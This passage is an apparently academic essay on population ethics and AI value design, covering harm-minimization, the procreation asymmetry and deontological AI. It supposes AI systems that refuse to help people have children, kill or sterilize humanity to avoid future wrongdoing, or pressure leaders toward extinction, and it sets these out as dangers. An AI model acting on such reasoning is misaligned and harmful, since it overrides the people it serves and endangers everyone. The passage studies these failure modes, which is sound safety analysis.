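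He also suggests measuring harm by a person's expected welfare. A child with a 99.9% chance of 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of −100 has an expected welfare of 998.9, so creating the child does no expected harm. This is a good answer when the AI can't tell in advance who will suffer, but a person whose life will certainly be good can still have a worse life than they could have had.

Pummer's solution in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* is to distinguish reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it. Suffering in a new life is a reason that requires us not to create it, while happiness is a reason that permits us to create it. Parents could then choose whether to have a child. This distinction is harder to build into an AI that maximizes a single quantity, because anything that counts in favour of an outcome makes such an AI more likely to bring it about.

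### Good lives that could have been better

Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discusses a case from Jacob Ross in which harm minimization is bad for someone who exists whatever happens.

| Option | Anne | Bob | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | does not exist | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Option 2 gives both people good lives, but Bob could have had 1,000 under option 3, which makes Anne's life terrible. A harm minimizer therefore chooses option 1, which leaves Anne with 1 instead of 10 and Bob with no life. Without option 3, it would choose option 2.

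An AI with a lot of resources would face this problem constantly, because it could usually have given any one new person more by giving others less. Suppose it creates a trillion people at 1,000 units each, but could have given any one of them 10,000. Each falls 9,000 units short, so the total harm is 9,000 trillion units, even though every life is very good. Killing the 8 billion existing people would do less than 0.2% as much harm.

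Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have proposed more careful theories, on which an act is wrong only if somebody could reasonably object to it. Under McDermott's theory, a person can object to an act if some alternative would be better for them and do less total harm. Bob can't object to option 2, because the only option he would prefer does more harm. In the case of the three futures, the minds in A+ could object that B is better for them and does less harm, but nobody could object to A or B. Horton's conditions are different but also permit only A and B. Either theory would permit an AI to spare the people alive now or to kill them.

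Campbell shows that both theories also have a strange implication for people with bad lives. Suppose the options are Ella alone at −9, Ella and Fred both at 1, or Ella at −10 and Fred at 1,000. On McDermott's theory, Ella can't object to being left alone at −9, because the option that would help her gives Fred 999 less than he could have had. Campbell proves that any theory on which harmless acts are always permissible has at least one of four defects: a worse version of the problem in Ross's case, sadism of the kind in Ella's case, permission for unlimited harm, or situations in which every option is wrong. Thornley (2023), in *The procreation asymmetry, improvable-life avoidance and impairable-life acceptance*, finds an acute version of the first defect in Horton's theory and in a similar one by Abelard Podgorski.

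### An AI that believes creating people is wrong

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers an AI that follows moral rules instead of adding up welfare. Many deontologists, who judge acts by duties as well as by consequences, think reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. On such a view, harming someone is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater. Creating a child causes both pain and pleasure, and in a typical life the pleasure may not exceed the pain by that much, in which case creating the child is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that most lives are very bad, which this argument doesn't need.

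An AI with this belief might refuse to help anyone have children, or it might switch itself off. Deontological rules usually concern an agent's own actions, so a rule against creating people wouldn't obviously require the AI to stop others from creating them. D'Alessandro describes two ways in which the AI could still be dangerous.

The AI might expect people to use it, or a modified version of it, to settle other planets or mass-produce digital minds. If it wanted to minimize its own future wrongdoing, it could prevent this by killing or disabling us first. By its own standards, disabling about 10¹⁰ people would be a much smaller wrong than helping to create 10²³ or more. Even if it refused to commit any wrong in the process, it might consider painless sterilization acceptable.

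The AI might also care whether other agents follow the rule. It could then try to persuade us to stop having children, perhaps by convincing a few leaders who could influence or coerce everyone else. D'Alessandro argues that an extinction we agreed to under such pressure would still be a tragedy. In a less drastic scenario, the AI might offer to help extend our lives if we gave up plans to create more people. That would suit many people alive now but would still leave humanity without descendants.

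Adding an absolute rule against killing people doesn't easily solve the problem. Almost every act carries some chance of killing someone, so a rule against any risk would forbid almost everything the AI could do. A rule that applied only above some level of risk would still need to specify what the AI should do when every option exceeded that level.

D'Alessandro also considers a weaker asymmetry that counts a harm only twice as much as a benefit of the same size. Having children would then usually be permissible, but the view would start to resemble ordinary consequentialism, because good new lives would count in favour of an outcome. In the choice between A+ and B, killing the 8 billion would count as a loss of 32 trillion instead of 16 trillion, but the minds would still gain more than 100,000 trillion.
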